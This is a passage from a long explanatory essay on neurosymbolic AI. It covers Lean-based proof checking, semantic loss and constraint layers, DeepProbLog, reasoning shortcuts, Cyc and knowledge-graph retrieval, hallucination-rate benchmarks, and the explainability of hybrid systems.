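The point about the library is strong. Mathlib already had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but it still lacks the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, and one attempt just to state that conjecture runs to over 10,000 additional lines. Even within mathematics, checking is much easier where people have already formalized the relevant concepts. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this work accumulates, since later researchers can reuse every object and lemma that someone adds. Few other fields have such a large shared collection of exact definitions.

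The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker because Deep Blue was built to play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that people also use to write software and answer ordinary questions. Models also don't always need expert guidance to produce new mathematics. According to Torres, *Quanta* reported that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

The opposing reading is that a general network learned to use an existing tool. According to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026), people no longer need to write Lean or Python code because AI can generate it. AlphaProof was already using Lean in 2024, so Lean's existence can't explain the progress since then. Mathlib has grown and the checking tools have improved, but the networks have changed more. Seven Lean experts write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues,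 2026) that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally". Informal proofs don't use Lean, so better use of Lean can't be the whole explanation.

Marcus could reply that the companies may have used Lean to reward correct proofs during training, in which case some of the skill at informal proof would come from Lean too. Outsiders can't settle that without knowing how the models were trained. Either way, the opposing reading is more convincing about who found the proof than about why anyone should believe it. Nobody could have trusted 17 million lines just because a language model had written them. The Riemann proof therefore supports the claim that symbolic components make AI more reliable, and it suggests that for very long arguments they may be the only practical way to get a guarantee, but it gives no reason to think the network itself should have contained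 a logic engine.

### Checking outside mathematics

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws the opposite conclusion to Marcus about what comes next. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Both think success depends on checking, but they disagree about how much of the world can be checked. Testing covers much more than formal proof does. The Schema harness, for instance, did well on ARC-AGI-3 by testing its programs against past observations, without proving anything about the games.

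Software is the closest case to mathematics. In an interview with The Peterman Post, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura says that if people can express in mathematics what they care about in a program, they can verify it in Lean. A common method is to state what must be true before each instruction runs and what will be true afterwards. Lean's website gives the example of binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The theorem is that if the search finds nothing, no entry in the range equals the number. No practical set of tests could establish that for every list. But the theorem applies only to sorted lists, and another part of the program could pass in an unsorted one.

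De Moura names complexity as a challenge in verifying software, and most programs have no such theorem. Developers instead compile the code and run tests, which Chiatti and colleagues count as empirical checks that filter out invalid outputs. These checks let a coding agent try again after a failure, much as Lean does for a proof. But unlike a proof that Lean accepts, a program that passes every test can still be wrong, so repeated attempts may end with an undetected error.

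In the sciences, Lean can check deductions but not data. Its list of recent projects includes libraries for mathematical statistics and economic theory. A researcher could use the statistics library to prove that a method gives unbiased estimates if the samples are independent, but whether the samples in a particular study were independent depends on what happened in the laboratory. *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) makes the same contrast between mathematical proof and the experiments and data of neuroscience. Experiments do test ideas, but they are slow and expensive. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, making a hundred attempts is practical when a program can judge them, but not when each one needs a clinical trial.

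On business, Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who says that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. Tax software already applies rates and thresholds exactly, so a tax return resembles Logic-LM's puzzles, and the risk is that the model will translate the facts incorrectly. If it records a family dinner as a business expense, the return will be wrong even though the arithmetic is right. Much less of a contract negotiation can be checked. A program can confirm that the payments add up and the dates are consistent, but whether the terms are good depends on what each side wants and what it would have accepted instead.

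## Forcing outputs to obey logical rules

A program can't determine whether a treatment plan is the best one for a patient, but it can check whether the plan combines two drugs that doctors must never prescribe together. In many tasks, nobody can check the whole answer, but some requirements on it are exact. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) distinguish between encouraging a network to meet such requirements and enforcing them. Penalizing violations during training makes them rarer, but ruling them out requires a mechanism that checks, restricts or repairs every output while the system is in use.

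### A penalty in training

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced a widely used penalty of this kind, the semantic loss. A network gives each of several statements a probability pᵢ of being true, and a rule α permits only some combinations of them. The loss is

L(α, p) = −log Σ P(x), summed over every combination x that satisfies α

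Here P(x) is the product of pᵢ for each statement that is true in x and 1 − pᵢ for each that is false.

Suppose the rule is that exactly one of A and B is true, and the network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.4.

| A | B | Probability | Obeys the rule? | Probability if a layer enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | Yes | 0.857 |
| False | True | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Yes | 0.143 |
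| True | True | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | No | 0 |
| False | False | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | No | 0 |

The permitted combinations have a total probability of 0.56, so the loss is −log 0.56, or about 0.58. Training would mainly lower B's probability, because a decrease of 0.01 there adds 0.006 to the total, while an increase of 0.01 in A's probability adds only 0.002. The rule doesn't determine which of the two is true, so developers add the semantic loss to the ordinary loss on labelled examples.

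The semantic loss depends only on what the rule means, while penalties that use fuzzy logic also depend on how it is worded. In one common version, "A or B, but not both" is true to degree 0.60, while the logically equivalent "A without B, or B without A" is true to degree 0.52.

Xu and colleagues tested their semantic loss by training a network to find the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing. Without the loss, the network classified 86% of individual connections correctly, but only 7% of its answers formed a path between the right two points. With the loss, 70% did, and the share of completely correct answers rose from 6% to 29%. In another test, predicting how people rank types of sushi, the loss raised the share of valid rankings from 3% to 55%.

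A rule can also partly replace labels. In a set of pictures of handwritten digits, the rule that each picture shows exactly one digit provides a training signal even for unlabelled pictures. The rule raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4% when only 100 pictures had labels, but made almost no difference when all of them did.

These are large gains for one extra term in the training objective, but 30% of the grid answers were still not valid paths. The rule is used only during training, so the finished network runs as fast as any other, but nothing prevents it from breaking the rule. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) add in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that even a network with zero semantic loss in training may break the rule on new inputs.

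### A layer that enforces the rule

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, build the rule into the network's last layer instead. For an input x and a possible output y, the layer computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

where q is the probability of y before the rule applies, c is 1 if y obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the total probability of all outputs that obey it. In the example Z is 0.56, and dividing by it turns 0.48 into 0.857 and 0.08 into 0.143. The forbidden combinations get a probability of exactly zero, so no input, however strange, can make the layer output both A and B.

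The layer is most useful when the network's separate estimates conflict. If the network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.7, a program that accepted every statement above 0.5 would accept both and break the rule. The layer assigns a probability of 0.39 to "only A" and 0.61 to "only B", so it outputs "only B".

### Learning digits from their sums

The logic programming language DeepProbLog extends this arithmetic to whole programs. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) use it to learn to add handwritten digits from pairs of pictures labelled only with their sum.

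The program has two lines. One declares a neural predicate, digit(X, Y), whose probability is whatever the network gives to picture X showing the digit Y. The other defines addition: two pictures add up to Z if the first shows N1, the second shows N2, and Z is N1 + N2. For a picture of 0 and a picture of 1, with the label 1, training goes like this:

1. The program works out which digits could add up to 1, namely 0 and 1, or 1 and 0.
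2. The network gives the first picture a probability of 0.8 of being 0 and 0.1 of being 1. For the second picture, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6.
3. The program computes the probability that the sum is 1, which is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise this number. Its derivative is 0.6 with respect to the first picture being 0, and 0.2 with respect to its being 1, so the correct reading gets three times as strong a push.

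The calculation in step 3 is weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that make a statement true. The semantic loss and Ahmed and colleagues' layer use the same operation, which also gave the 0.56 in the earlier example.

| Training examples | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

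The advantage is largest when data are scarce, because the plain network has to learn the sums of 100 pairs of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to tell ten digits apart. DeepProbLog is also less affected by bad labels. When the researchers replaced 60% of the labels with random numbers, it scored 92.9%, against 52.7% for the plain network.

The addition rule also extends to longer numbers. Without further training, the network trained on single digits correctly added 93.4% of pairs of two-digit numbers. A plain network trained on 15,000 such pairs reached 60.9%. This is good evidence for premise 4, that symbolic components supply rules over variables, and the copying network of 1998 did not generalise in this way. But people wrote the rule, and a short rule describes addition completely.

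### The cost of exact counting

Weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method is always fast, and thirty true-or-false statements have more than a billion combinations.

Many systems first compile the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Each count then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. In Manhaeve and colleagues' addition task, preparing the circuit took about 0.01 seconds per example, and running the network and the circuit took 0.002. For a simplified poker game, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. Programs can save and reuse circuits, and single-digit addition needs only 19, one for each possible sum. But for some rules, the circuit grows exponentially.

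A problem's structure sometimes offers a way around this. Two 15-digit numbers contain 30 digits, which makes 10³⁰ combinations. *DeepProofLog* (2025) describes adding such numbers one column at a time, as in school arithmetic, and passing the probability of a carry to the next column. Each column then has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases.

Other systems approximate the count, for example by counting only the most probable combinations, and so lose the guarantee. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) avoid counting with a layer called CASPER, which takes one variable at a time and picks the most probable value that the rule still permits, given the choices already made. Before the system is used, a compiler derives extra rules so that no early choice can leave a later variable without a permitted value. In tests on finding paths across 30 × 30 maps from the game Warcraft, exact methods ran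 out of time and approximate ones produced valid paths less than 7% of the time, while every path from CASPER was valid.

The example with A and B shows a disadvantage of deciding one variable at a time. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B of 0.7, a layer that decides A first accepts A and then has to reject B, although "only B" has a higher probability in a full count. The output always obeys the rule, but it can depend on the order of the variables, which the user chooses.

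A valid output can still be wrong. A Sudoku grid, for example, can obey every rule about rows, columns and boxes without solving the given puzzle. CASPER got 66% of Sudoku boards completely right, compared with 25% for the strongest rival that could handle the task, but about a third of its boards were still wrong.

### Training with rules that have no derivative

Marra and colleagues consider it a misconception that the symbolic part must be differentiable, as LeCun assumed when he objected to built-in rules. In the digit example, N1 + N2 = 1 is either true or false for each pair of digits. Training needs only the derivative of the probability that it is true (0.50 here), and that probability changes smoothly with the network's outputs.

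The symbolic part can even be an ordinary solver whose internal workings are hidden from the training procedure. In abductive learning, the solver looks for symbols that fit the known answer and are as close as possible to the network's output. If the network classifies two pictures as 3 and 5 but the correct sum is 9, the solver might return 4 and 5, which are then used as training labels. Other methods run a solver several times on slightly altered inputs and estimate from the results how to adjust the network.

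So LeCun's objection describes a difficulty with the method but doesn't rule it out. The extra solver calls take time, and the labels they produce may be wrong. In the example, 3 and 6 would have fitted the sum as well as 4 and 5.

### Grammars for language models

Software can make a language model follow a grammar by giving zero probability to any token that would break the grammar. If a database field accepts only digits, the software removes every other token before it picks one, so the output always has the right form. Chiatti and colleagues class this method with layers that give zero probability to forbidden outputs.

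But removing tokens one at a time can badly distort the model's output. Suppose a hospital form accepts only "no allergy" and "penicillin allergy". The model gives "no" a probability of 90% as the first word, but then gives "record found" 99% and "allergy" only 1%. It gives "penicillin" 10% as the first word, followed by "allergy" with 90%. The complete answers therefore have these probabilities:

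| Answer | Model's own probability | Share of valid answers | Share when software filters each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no allergy" | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| "penicillin allergy" | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

The model assigns a penicillin allergy ten times the probability of no allergy. But the software chooses one word at a time, and it picks "no" as the first word nine times out of ten, because "no record found" is a very likely answer. The rules forbid that answer and permit only "allergy" after "no", so the output becomes "no allergy".

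To get the proportions right, the software would have to calculate the total probability of all valid ways to finish the text, which is the counting problem again on a far larger scale. It could instead let the model write complete answers and throw away the invalid ones. Only 9.9% of the answers in this example are valid, so getting a valid one would take about ten tries on average. The best solution here is to let the form accept "no record found".

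A grammar controls only the form of an answer. When GPT-4 translated law school questions into logic, a grammar could have prevented many of the cases where the translation didn't run, but it would not have ruled out "Dan > Eve", which was grammatical but wrong.

### Shields for agents

A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes against a formal specification and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. It can also operate during training, when an agent learning by trial and error might otherwise try something dangerous. Marra and colleagues note that software, like robots, needs shields because it can affect the world. A harness that blocks a coding agent from deleting files outside a project folder is a simple shield.

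Shields have to look ahead, because intervening just before a collision is too late. A car travelling at speed v with braking rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 400/10 = 40 metres, so the shield must start braking at least that far from an obstacle. On ice, where the braking rate might be only 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres. A shield designed for a dry road would brake too late there, even though its logic was correct.

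Marra and colleagues say that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. When these are uncertain, the shield may guarantee only a probability of safety, and looking further ahead can make the computation much harder.

### What the guarantee covers

An enforced rule can guarantee that a car will stop if the symbol for "pedestrian" is on, but pedestrians and regulators want to know that the car will stop whenever a pedestrian is there. That also requires a neural network to turn the symbol on for every pedestrian, and usually there is only a measured success rate for this step. If the network detects 99.9% of pedestrians, the rule does not protect the one in a thousand it misses.

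The rule also has to be right. A layer that blocks dangerous combinations of drugs will let through any combination missing from its list. Rules that are too strict also cause errors. In the first example, the network assigned a probability of 0.32 to A and B both being true. If both were true, the enforcing layer would have made the correct answer impossible.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Even when the rule is right and the system makes no mistakes in testing, its symbols may not mean what their names suggest. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that learns from dashcam pictures labelled only "stop" or "go", with the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network could learn to turn on the red-light symbol for pedestrians as well. It would still get every label right, because the car must stop for both.

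In a reasoning shortcut, a system obeys its rules and gives correct answers while its symbols have the wrong meanings. This does no harm if people need only the right decision in familiar conditions. But suppose an ambulance reuses a network that learned to treat pedestrians as red lights. An ambulance may cross a red light in an emergency if nobody is on the road, so it would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on. An explanation based on the symbols would also be misleading, since it would mention a red light that wasn't there.

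Manhaeve and colleagues found an even simpler case when they gave DeepProbLog three pictures of digits at a time and told it only that the first two added up to the third. The network soon classified every picture as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0.

Shortcuts become possible when more than one way of assigning meanings fits all the training labels, and the network is flexible enough to learn a wrong one. For example, suppose the rule is "exactly one of A and B", and a network sees pictures of 00, 01, 10 and 11, labelled only by whether exactly one digit is 1. The network can mistake 00 for 11, or 01 for 10, without getting a label wrong. Each of the four pictures has two readings that fit its label, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign meanings, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network has to process each digit separately and in the same way, the only shortcut left is to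 read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

More varied training data can help. If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could get both sums right while reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every wrong reading, because the first sum fixes the value of 5, which then fixes 3 and 4, and 3 fixes 2. But no number of "stop" and "go" labels can make the car distinguish pedestrians from red lights, because its rule treats them alike.

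The copying network had a similar problem, because its training data fit more than one rule. In a neurosymbolic system the designers supply the rule, but the system still has to learn what the symbols in it mean, and the data may fit more than one meaning. This weakens premise 4. A symbolic component can supply a rule about pedestrians without reliably connecting the word to the people on the road. Switching to a different symbolic method doesn't help if it applies the same rule to the same symbols.

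### Remedies and their price

| Remedy | How it helps | Price or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the symbols as well as the answers | Teaches the intended meanings directly | Expensive; in the worst case, every combination of symbols needs labels |
| Add a rule | If red and green lights are never on together, a pedestrian at a green light can't count as a red light | Someone has to find a suitable rule, and addition has none to add |
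| Train on a second task with the same symbols | Fewer meanings fit both tasks | Needs a second set of labels, and some shortcuts may survive |
| Make the network redraw its input from the symbols | Two different digits can't share a symbol | Doesn't prevent swaps; impractical for street scenes |
| Process each object separately | Prevents confusion between objects, without extra labels | Something has to isolate the objects first |
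| Reward varied predictions | Discourages answers such as "every digit is 0" | Doesn't ensure that the meanings are right |

Combining addition and multiplication does not quite solve the problem in Marconato and colleagues' two-sum example, although they present it as a complete solution. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both the sums and the products right.

In small tasks, a few labels can be enough for networks to learn the intended meanings. Manhaeve and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether two coins in a picture showed the same side. Without labels for individual coins, the networks learned the intended meanings in 11 of 100 runs, learned other meanings that fitted equally well in 33, and found no solution in 56. When one coin was also labelled in ten examples, they learned the intended meanings in 92 runs. Rewarding varied predictions also fixed the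 network that classified every digit as 0, but only when the reward had enough weight. It failed at a weight of 2, worked in some runs at 4, and worked consistently at 8.

Shortcuts are much harder to prevent in real driving scenes. Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies. Researchers have tried four of them, including labelling the symbols, on a data set of such scenes, and none of the four prevented every shortcut.

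If shortcuts remain, a system can at least show which symbols are doubtful. A method called bears trains a small group of networks, typically five to ten, and pushes each towards a different set of symbol meanings that fits the labels. The networks will tend to agree about green lights, which the car's rule treats differently from everything else, and to disagree about pedestrians and red lights. Users can see from the disagreement that they shouldn't rely on those symbols, and developers can see which ones to label next.

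## Grounding answers in knowledge graphs

A system can obey every rule it has and still state a false fact. A physician asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer, and it cited an article in the *European Journal of Internal Medicine*. The journal and the authors' names were real, but the article did not exist. Lenat and Marcus, who retell the case, explain that language models learn to produce plausible text, which need not be correct. Such inventions are usually called hallucinations.

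Advocates of symbols propose keeping facts outside the network, where a program can look them up. In a catalogue of journal articles, for example, a program can check whether an article is listed, and an editor can correct one entry without changing the others. A language model has no separate entry for each fact that an editor could correct, because its knowledge is spread across billions of weights.

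### Facts entered by hand

Doug Lenat's Cyc is the most ambitious attempt to write down common-sense knowledge. Its staff read random pieces of text and looked for things the writer had taken for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. So Cyc needs to include the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs.

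A specialist would generalise the first fact to "animals have heads", write it in logic and add related facts, for example that a horse keeps the same head all its life. A software tool flagged any existing entry that seemed to contradict the new one. Often both entries were right in different contexts, such as different years, so the specialist assigned each to its own context.

Building Cyc's knowledge base took about 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of assertions. It would have taken far longer without general rules. Cyc would need around a hundred million separate statements to record that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The staff instead gave it the standard biological classification and a single rule that two groups don't overlap unless one belongs to the other.

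Reasoning in a language as expressive as Cyc's is slow, so Cyc uses specialised reasoners wherever it can. One of them stores in advance every place that contains a given place, so Cyc can confirm in one step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc also had a general theorem prover for everything else, but Lenat says in a footnote that his team switched it off about a decade before the 2023 paper, after it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. Cyc can therefore express many statements whose consequences it could not work out in a reasonable time.

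Knowledge graphs store facts as subject, relation and object, such as "Austin, located in, Texas". This makes lookups fast but leaves out much of what Cyc can express.

### What became of the plan for Cyc

Lenat and Marcus suggested that Cyc and a language model could check each other, and that Cyc could also supply training text. People seldom write down something as obvious as the fact that cats can breathe, and ChatGPT gave a wrong answer when asked whether Vladimir Putin believes they can. Cyc could generate billions of such obvious statements and remove false ones from the training data. A language model could in turn translate ordinary text into Cyc's logic, and Cyc would test whether it could already prove or disprove each new statement.

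Their nearest example of this in practice used statistics instead of a language model. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistical analysis linked genetic mutations to diseases, but many of the links were unreliable. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link, such as one from a mutation through a protein to early osteoporosis. The chain usually implied something else that researchers could check in the patients' records, for example slightly raised vitamin D. This is a sensible division of labour, since the explanations are ultimately judged against patient data, but Lenat and Marcus give no figures for how often the chains passed that check.

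Lenat died in August 2023, a month after the date on the paper. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, Stephen Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but added that he had never managed to use it. Yuxi Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, is much harsher. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence after 30 million rules and 200 million dollars, and adds that Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Liu recalls Lenat's prediction that Cyc would start learning by reading once it knew enough. The breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly said was near never came.

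Cycorp continued to offer Cyc to businesses for uses such as running hospitals and supply chains. There seems to be no published evaluation of Cyc working with a language model, so the plan remains untested. Language models can now read ordinary text, which Lenat hoped Cyc would learn to do, and engineers connect them to stores of facts much simpler than Cyc.

### From a question to a cited answer

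Chiatti and colleagues describe knowledge graphs as a standard way to represent things and their relationships, governed by an ontology, which is a set of types and constraints. An ontology might require, for example, that every person have exactly one date of birth. Suppose someone asks a system with such a graph, "How old was the author of *Frankenstein* when the book came out?" A typical pipeline has six steps:

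1. **Recognise the entities.** A language model picks out "Frankenstein" as the name of something, and "author" and "came out" as relations.
2. **Link them to the graph.** The graph may have separate nodes for the novel, the 1931 film and the fictional scientist. The words "the book" point to the novel.
3. **Write a query, or select a ready-made one.** The query asks for the novel's author, that person's date of birth and the novel's date of publication.
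4. **Retrieve the facts.** The database returns Mary Shelley, 30 August 1797 and 1 January 1818.
5. **Generate the answer.** The model, or preferably a date function, works out that she was 20, and the model puts this into a sentence.
6. **Cite the source.** If the graph records where each fact came from, the program attaches those references.

The fourth step is exact, and the sixth can be exact if the program copies the references instead of having the model generate them. Copying them would have prevented the invented journal article. The other steps usually depend on a neural network.

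### Text retrieval and GraphRAG

Most systems that look things up search text rather than a graph. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a program cuts documents into passages and uses a neural network to turn each into a vector. It also turns the question into a vector, finds the passages whose vectors are most similar and puts them into the model's prompt. Nobody has to design an ontology, and the passages keep reasons and qualifications that a graph would drop. But a page that gives Shelley's date of birth may not resemble a question about *Frankenstein*, so the search can miss it.

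GraphRAG, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, automatically builds a graph from a collection of documents. A language model reads every passage and lists the people, places and things in it, along with how they are related. The program merges duplicates and groups closely connected items, and the model writes a summary of each group. These summaries help answer questions about the whole collection that no single passage can answer, such as "What are the most common complaints in these letters?"

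| | Curated knowledge graph | Text retrieval | GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what it contains | People, or programs following their rules | The writers of the documents | A language model reading the documents |
| Suits | Exact questions that combine several facts | Questions that one passage answers | Questions about connections or themes across documents |
| Main cost | Building and updating the graph | Searching, and reading the passages found | Processing every document in advance |
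| Typical error | The fact is missing | The search finds the wrong passage | The model extracted the relation wrongly |

A graph doesn't always help. Suppose it contains each fact a question needs with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It then has all three facts in the *Frankenstein* question about 73% of the time. A text search does better if it has an 80% chance of finding one passage that states Shelley's age. If it has to find three separate passages, each with an independent 80% chance, it finds all of them only 51% of the time. So a graph helps most when no single passage states the answer.

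GraphRAG's graph also deserves less trust than a curated one, though it looks just as orderly, because a language model built it. If the model misreads a document, the graph stores the error as a fact. Every later answer that uses that fact will repeat the error, with a real document as its source.

### Where the answer goes wrong

The *Frankenstein* question shows how errors can enter around an exact database lookup.

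| Failure | Answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong link | 34 | The program chose a node for the revised edition of 1831 |
| Wrongly merged nodes | 58 | GraphRAG confused Mary Shelley with her mother, the writer Mary Wollstonecraft, born in 1759 |
| Wrong query | 21 | The query subtracted 1797 from 1818 and ignored the birthday |
| Ignored result | 18 | The model had read many texts saying that Shelley began the story at 18 |

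None of these answers looks absurd, except perhaps 58, and the database would report no error for any of them. An ontology can expose some mistakes. If the merged node has two dates of birth, it breaks the rule that a person has only one. But no rule about types or numbers of values would catch the query that returns 21, because the facts it uses are all correct. To ensure that the answer contains the retrieved value, a program can insert it into a fixed sentence, but this makes answers less flexible.

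A missing fact may do less harm, because an empty result is a warning. Lenat and Marcus stress that being unable to conclude something is different from concluding that it is false. But there is no such warning when a question asks for a list or a total. If a graph holds five of an author's seven novels, a query that counts them returns 5, with no sign that two are missing.

Programs can also try to fill gaps in the graph by predicting missing links. Chiatti and colleagues describe two families of methods. One turns the graph's nodes into vectors and proposes relations between nodes whose vectors fit. The other, which includes a system called AnyBURL, learns explicit rules from the graph and applies them, for instance to suggest new uses for existing drugs. Checking the predictions against the ontology removes those that break a constraint. But a false prediction can satisfy every constraint,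 and once someone adds it to the graph, a plausible guess looks like a recorded fact, which is very close to the problem the graph was meant to solve.

Outdated facts are harder to notice. If a company has changed its chief executive and nobody has updated the graph, the system will name the previous one and cite a reliable source. Adding dates to facts, as Cyc's contexts do, helps only if someone enters the change. Still, an editor can update the graph in a minute, while correcting a language model's weights may have unforeseen effects on its other answers.

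### Models that say they don't know

A system can also avoid inventing facts by declining to answer, and this needs no graph. Lenat and Marcus's list of requirements for trust includes something similar. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a company that compares AI models, measures how often they guess. Its factual questions cover business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The "hallucination rate" is

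wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It measures whether the model guessed wrongly or declined to answer those questions.

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
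| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |

The two OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). They measure the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so they do not mean that more than half of all its answers are false. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, the highest of any model. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model got about 12% of the questions wrong, and the remaining 9% were partly right or not attempted. Its hallucination rate was therefore 12/21, or about 57%.

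A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, either. LFM3-1.7B is very small, as its name indicates, yet it guesses far less than GPT-6.2 Astra. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a perfect rate of 0%, though its net score would also be 0.

"Hallucination rate" can also refer to other measures. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later that day 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model. The gap is so large that OpenAI and Artificial Analysis were almost certainly counting different things, so a hallucination rate can't be interpreted without its formula.

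### Why abstaining looks like a matter of training

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy but still guesses on more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, while a tiny model mostly abstains. These results don't fit the idea that models guess because they lack stored facts, in which case models that know more should guess less.

Incentives offer a better explanation. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most evaluations reward correct answers and don't penalise wrong ones, which encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and silence earns 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering pays on average when

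p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

With no penalty for wrong answers, a guess is worth making even if it has only a one in a hundred chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, as in the net score, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of 9, it should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. The same arithmetic applies to rewards during training, if the model has a usable estimate of p.

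Rates have also changed quickly from one model to the next. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Its successor's rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points, so the newer model did not simply refuse more questions that it could have answered. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from the test, so these older rates are not strictly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, but that change is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

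Reasoning effort matters too. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). More reasoning may sometimes lead a model to rationalize an answer.

These results don't prove that training is the cause, because the companies have not explained what they changed. They may even have used knowledge graphs to produce training data, much as Lenat and Marcus wanted to use Cyc. But the results are strong evidence against the claim that a model must consult a separate store of symbols for each answer to avoid making things up. Gemini 4 Argon shows that a language model can learn to decline to answer in the great majority of cases where it lacks the right answer, at least on single factual questions. Long reports with hundreds of connected claims may be harder.

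Abstaining doesn't supply the missing fact, however. A hospital can't get today's list of drug recalls from a model trained last spring. It needs a current source, and a curated graph is a good one if the answer has to combine several exact facts. The model still needs to abstain when a query to the graph returns nothing. Otherwise it may guess from memory, and the user may mistake the guess for a fact from the graph.

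## Whether symbols make a system explainable

A citation lets a user check a fact, but it doesn't explain why the system chose that fact or what the system concluded from it. Advocates of symbols expect hybrid systems to do better because anyone can read a rule. Whether they are right depends on what "explanation" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

### Trace, reason and general account

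The copying network of 1998, which returned 1110 when it should have copied 1111, has an explanation of each kind:

- A trace records the steps that led to one output. For this network, it is the full list of multiplications and additions.
- A reason explains one output in terms that a person can follow. Every training number ended in 0, so training pushed the last digit towards 0.
- A general account describes how the system behaves across cases. The network copies every digit except the last, where it always puts 0.

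The trace is exact, but few people would learn anything from it. The general account leaves out all the arithmetic, yet it predicts the network's answer to any new number. The special risk with a reason is that it can be easy to follow and still be false. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate, though it need not list every computation.

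### Rudin's case for readable models

Many companies use a model that nobody can read and add a second, simpler model to explain it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that this is a mistake when a decision has serious consequences. She reasons that a completely faithful explanation would compute the same thing as the original model and could replace it, while any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% is wrong.

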